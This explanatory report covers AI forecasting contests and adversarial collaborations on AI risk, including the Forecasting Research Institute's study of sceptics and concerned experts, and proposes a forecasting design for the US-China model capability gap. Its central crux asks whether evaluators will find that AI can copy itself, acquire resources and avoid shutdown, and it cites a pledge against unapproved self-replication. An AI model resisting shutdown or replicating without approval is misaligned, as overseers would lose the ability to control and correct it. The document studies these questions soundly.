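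AI models can now make forecasts without the career incentives that can bias human analysts. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, professional forecasters competed with the best AI bots in four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals were ahead in all four, although in one the difference could have been chance. The models have improved a great deal since then. A government that used them on questions about China would have to check them for national bias, since the graders in the experiment on source framing agreed less with statements attributed to Chinese sources.

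None of these resolved AI questions was about the distance between American and Chinese models. One public prediction does address it, but would be hard to score. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the American leaders on "a major leaderboard", and names two leaderboards as examples. Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding in July 2026, which a hawk could count as fulfilling the prediction even if a sceptic would not. The website adds that a Chinese lead would have to last long enough to change how the market sees China, which leaves even more room for argument.

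### Distant questions and busy officials

Forecasts about the end of 2027 can be checked soon enough to be useful, but many of the most important forecasts can't. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel includes AI specialists, economists, policy researchers, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth round of questions, in 2026, which covered how AI will have affected society by 2040 and when AGI will arrive. The institute repeats its questions every year or so, which lets it see whether people change their minds, but it can't yet tell whose forecasts are right.

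One way around the delay is to score people on how well they predict the forecasts of another skilled group. In one experiment, this produced forecasts as accurate as those from ordinary scoring. But in a second, only 12 of the 19 participants who answered a follow-up survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed, according to *Research summary*. Some had adjusted their answers because they thought the other group might be biased. That would be a serious problem for questions about China, because if everyone expected the other panel to be hawkish, forecasters would score well by giving hawkish answers, whatever they believed.

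Careless wording can also make a prediction about a panel's answers look like a prediction about AI progress. The institute asked its experts what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A critic objected in November 2025 that the two are different. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

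Discussion doesn't necessarily help with long-range forecasts. For *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five policy experts spent three hours on whether a government-led project would build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone in the United States builds one by 2035. The forecasters put the probability at 28% on average and the experts at 40%, and talking to each other barely changed their estimates. They may have shared their evidence and honestly weighed it differently. Nobody had much reason to give way, since the result wouldn't be known for years.

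Indexes can also change before a question closes. CAISI used different tests for DeepSeek's models in 2025 and 2026, so anyone forecasting in 2025 the size of the next gap it would report would also have had to guess which tests it would choose. Tournament organisers should state in advance which version of an index counts, and what happens if its publisher revises or abandons it.

An accurate forecast is useless if no official acts on it. CSET's *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* says that policymakers often care about big questions that nobody can forecast directly, and that they can't tell why a forecast matters from a number alone. CSET tried to solve these problems for a question about the future relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley. Its researchers interviewed stakeholders, divided the question into smaller ones that would have clear answers,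 and asked both the stakeholders and the crowd to forecast them. The comparison showed where the stakeholders disagreed and how the crowd judged those points.

An official deciding whether to tighten chip controls would need forecasts of the capability gap with and without tighter controls. Asking for both is useful because a forecaster who gives the same number twice evidently doesn't expect the controls to affect the gap. But the organisers could score only the forecast for the policy the government chose.

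## Adversarial collaboration between experts who disagree about AI

A forecasting tournament can show which of two people is more accurate, but it doesn't make them find out why they disagree. In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides of a dispute design a test together and agree in advance what evidence would count for each side. One detailed attempt to do this for AI examined the risk of a global catastrophe, not the gap between the United States and China. It hardly changed anyone's mind, but it identified the source of much of the disagreement.

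### How the method works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made adversarial collaboration widely known. He tried it in a 2001 study of a common error in judging probabilities, and in 2003 he argued that it would bring science closer to being a "cumulative social product". *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) lists an earlier example, a 1988 study in which researchers who disagreed about goal-setting designed the deciding experiments together.

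Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Cory Clark have since promoted the method. Its rules, which American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* sets out in part, are roughly these:

- Each side describes the other's view in terms the other accepts.
- Both sides agree beforehand which results would favour each view.
- Both accept that a result confirming the opponent's hypothesis counts against their own.
- They publish the results together, whichever side does better.

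Some projects also appoint a neutral referee.

Agreeing on the test beforehand probably does the most to limit motivated reasoning. Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your enemies close*, point out that the usual open-science reforms don't stop scholars from choosing definitions that protect a favourite theory. One researcher could measure the capability gap by votes on Arena and another by tests of hacking ability, and both could do careful work for years without contradicting each other. If they worked together, they would have to agree on a measure first, which Team B and the CIA never did.

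Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations and heard from 29. Most had found it harder than ordinary research, often because of long arguments over methods, but they reported few serious conflicts and thought the results were good. When asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. One respondent wrote that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Kahneman said more bluntly in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* that "people don't change their minds." The survey probably makes the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a project replied.

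### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which most participants underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, was mainly about threats to humanity. It rewarded people for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't spent enough time on the subject, or that the superforecasters had never heard the best arguments for worrying.

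The institute tested these explanations in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew AI well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

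The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The groups' median answers were as follows:

| | Start of project | End of project |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

These figures show what 22 people thought in the months after GPT-4's release, so they don't show what experts think now. The discussions contributed little even to the small change in the concerned group. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those six attributed this to new attention to AI risk from governments and the public.

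By the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. But the sceptics had a reading list on AI risk and question sessions with experts on it, while the concerned group had no equivalent course in scepticism. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid for the project and recommended many of the concerned participants, and its researchers were to judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. The project was therefore a better test of whether sceptics would become more worried than of whether the concerned group would become less so.

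### How much the cruxes explained

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely a catastrophe would be after a "yes". The researchers calculated the estimate each person would give after a "no".

The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, illustrate how it worked:

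| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if no | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A "yes" would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would, while a "no" would bring them closer together. Blake gave "yes" a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22%. Given that probability, the answer should on average narrow the gap by about one percentage point, or roughly 5%.

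The other questions narrowed the disagreement less or widened it. The table gives the median result across all 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

| What might happen by 2030 | Expected change in the gap |
|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 5.4% narrower |
| An AI-controlled robot assembles a complicated model car | 2.8% narrower |
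| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2.1% narrower |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 1.6% wider |
| The American government adopts at least four of twelve proposed AI policies | 7.1% wider |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 10.3% wider |

The last question widens the gap because the groups trust different people. Both groups expected the five researchers not to change their minds. If that proved correct, the concerned participants would become somewhat more worried, while the typical sceptic wouldn't change their view.

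These numbers are small partly for a mathematical reason. People who expect a piece of evidence to change their minds should already have moved some of the way. For example, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that to 1%. So any single question about 2030 is unlikely to settle a dispute about 2100.

On a question about rival nations, the median sceptic gave a 20% chance that one of the world's top four AI laboratories would be in a non-democracy by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave 10%. They were in effect disagreeing about China's prospects, but learning the answer would not have changed the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

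The sceptics also gave AI a higher chance of solving one of the famous mathematics problems by 2030, at 20% compared with 10% in the concerned group. But neither group expected a solution to change its view of the risk much.

### What the project did and didn't achieve

The project identified where the groups disagreed but did not bring them to agreement. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, an earlier online post, had expressed the hope that such a project would locate the disagreement.

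The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. These outcomes included extinction and a large fall in population or well-being. But the concerned group's median estimate of the year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

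They also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics relied on how slowly the world has usually changed and wanted to see AI do something dangerous first. The AI break-ins of 2026 are the kind of evidence the sceptics wanted, though they aren't enough to answer the question about METR.

These findings are less certain than their precision makes them appear. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes considering two deadly AI accidents, the second worse than the first, their median estimate of a catastrophe after such accidents was 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, their median was 17%, lower than their original estimate of the risk. The amount of disagreement also depends on which outcome is being forecast. Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's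 *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader broadly agreed with the concerned group about extremely bad outcomes but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely.

Since then, the Forecasting Research Institute has mostly measured and scored opinions rather than setting up more debates. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts of the 2022 tournament's 169 participants on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, so their records give little reason to trust one group over the other about 2100. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute also asked its current panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Such surveys can show whether opinions shift, but they don't require people who disagree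 to agree on a test.

### Accusing the other side of motivated reasoning

Each side can accuse the other of motivated reasoning. AI safety researchers have careers and funding that depend on the risk being serious, so they may want to believe in it. The usual reply is that the charge applies equally to AI developers, who gain money and status if people think the risk is small. Superforecasters also have a stake, because they have built their reputations on expecting slow change. Motivated reasoning could explain either side's view equally well, as it could in disputes about climate change or nuclear war, so it doesn't show who is right.

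The reply answers the usual charge well. But it goes too far if it means that motives explain nothing, because a directional motive should show in how unevenly people weigh welcome and unwelcome evidence.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning may be why so much discussion changed so little, but their results can't confirm it. For each group, the most informative event before 2030 would be a change of mind among people like themselves. This could reflect loyalty, or it could be a sensible inference, since people whose reasoning one trusts would presumably change their minds only if they had seen something important. Rosenberg and colleagues think sensible inference is the more likely explanation.

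An adversarial collaboration can test an accusation of bias if both sides agree on how to measure it. Bowes and colleagues (2025) did this for American politics in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry*. Psychologists had long disagreed about whether conservatives, extremists on both sides or neither group are especially slow to change their beliefs in response to evidence. The researchers announced their methods in advance and ran two studies with a total of 6,181 people. The paper's subtitle, "The Answer Depends on the Question", suggests that no position was fully supported. A similar study could give people who worry about AI and people who don't the same evidence and measure how much each group changes its beliefs.

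### A joint statement by two rival camps

In April 2025, two groups of writers published influential but conflicting accounts of AI's future. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* described superhuman AI rapidly transforming the world, while Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* argued that AI would spread gradually, like electricity. The groups then criticised each other publicly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed six of the rival essay's theses, and Kapoor and Narayanan explained in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground was hard to find.

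In July 2025 members of both camps spent two days at a CSET workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published that November in the magazine Asterisk, lists 11 points of agreement. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, wrote the first draft, and members of both camps edited it until they were satisfied it represented their views.

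Both sides agreed, among other things, that AI as capable as the best humans at virtually everything would probably not arrive before 2029, that nobody had solved the problem of making AI share human values, and that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. But Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, while the three *AI 2027* forecasters thought AI would more likely than not fully automate AI research within a decade.

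The statement is a lighter form of adversarial collaboration. Both sides approved the wording, but they set no test that either could fail. Many of their shared predictions are only that something is "possible", such as AI matching experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so they can't be scored. Both sides promised to work on measures that would show in advance which of their two futures was coming, which would bring the project closer to a full adversarial collaboration.

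All the authors expected that AI would still be unable to make new scientific discoveries independently in early 2029, but that forecast could be wrong even though opponents agreed on it.

### A design for the capability gap

Adversarial collaboration should suit the capability gap better than the risk of catastrophe, because much of the disagreement about the gap concerns the present and the next two years. But part of the dispute is only about definitions. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast debates about AI risk, separates disagreements about definitions, facts, causes and morals. Two people may agree on every fact but disagree about the size of the gap because one measures it by price and the other by hacking skill. No test result will settle that disagreement.

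At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists signed a statement that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Their work resembles the joint statement in *Asterisk* more than an adversarial collaboration, because they were looking for common ground on safety and didn't test rival estimates of the gap.

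An adversarial collaboration on the gap might look like this. The design is only an illustration, and its probabilities are invented. The main question would be:

*On 31 December 2028, will the best public Chinese model be less than three months behind the best public American one, by Epoch AI's method?*

Six participants would think the answer is probably yes, and six would think it is probably no. Each side would have three researchers who work in China and three who work in the United States. Dividing people by opinion rather than nationality would make it harder to treat the exercise as a contest between countries. No participant could work for a company whose models were being tested, and everyone would declare their funding and the policies they had supported.

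Recruiting the Chinese researchers would be the hardest part. Some might not feel free to say publicly that China is behind, or to say that it is ahead if that could provoke tighter chip controls. American participants with government jobs might face similar limits. Publishing forecasts under aliases, as Rosenberg and colleagues did, would help but might not protect people in such a small group.

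**Three cruxes.** Both sides would give probabilities for these questions, and say how each answer would change their forecast on the main question:

1. By 30 September 2027, will the best Chinese model score within five percentage points of the best American one, on average, on three private tests? Each side would write one test, and they would write the third together.
2. By 31 December 2027, will a Chinese company have released a model trained only on Chinese-made chips that is less than six months behind on Epoch's index?
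3. By 30 June 2028, will a Chinese model have held first place in Arena's overall text ranking for 30 days in a row?

The first question addresses the suspicion that Chinese models do well mainly on public tests. The second concerns whether China could keep up without American technology, though a model that passed might still have benefited from copying American models' answers. The third turns State of AI's loose prediction of a Chinese lead into one that can be scored, but it may be a poor crux, because someone who thinks Arena rewards style over ability would learn little from the result.

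For the first question, the two sides' answers might be:

| | Expect the gap to be small | Expect the gap to be large | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the Chinese model passes | 60% | 20% | |
| Main forecast now | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Main forecast if it passes | 80% | 52% | 28 points |
| Main forecast if it fails | 55% | 12% | 43 points |

The two sides would end up closer together whichever way the test went. The institute's method of combining their estimates gives a 38% chance of a pass, so the expected difference after the test is about 37 points. On average, the test would remove about a quarter of the disagreement, compared with 5% for the best crux on AI catastrophe. Real answers could easily fit this pattern less well.

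Disputed answers would go to three judges whom both sides accept, one each from China, the United States and a third country. A laboratory in the third country would run the private tests with the same settings for every model. It would use each test only once, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can see the questions. The second crux would need the most judgment, since outsiders can't easily check which chips a company used. The judges should decide beforehand which records would be enough, and cancel the question if no company provides them.

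AI could help with some of this work. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used it in a dispute between psychologists, which they describe in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. But a model from one of the companies being compared would be an awkward choice.

**Failure.** Continued disagreement at the end would not count as failure. The organisers would call the project a failure if any of these things happened:

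- After two months, one side still could not describe the other's view in terms the other accepted.
- No crux was expected to remove at least 10% of the disagreement.
- A participant tried to block publication after seeing the results.
- Fewer than half of the participants moved at least half as far as they had said they would.

The last condition would also give some evidence of motivated reasoning. Suppose the Chinese model passes the private tests, and a participant who had promised to go from 20% to 52% goes only to 26%. That is 19% of the promised change, the same share as the hedgehogs in Tetlock's study of experts. The participant might have a good reason, such as news of a much better American model in the meantime. But such reasons would be hard to believe if participants gave them only when the result was unwelcome.
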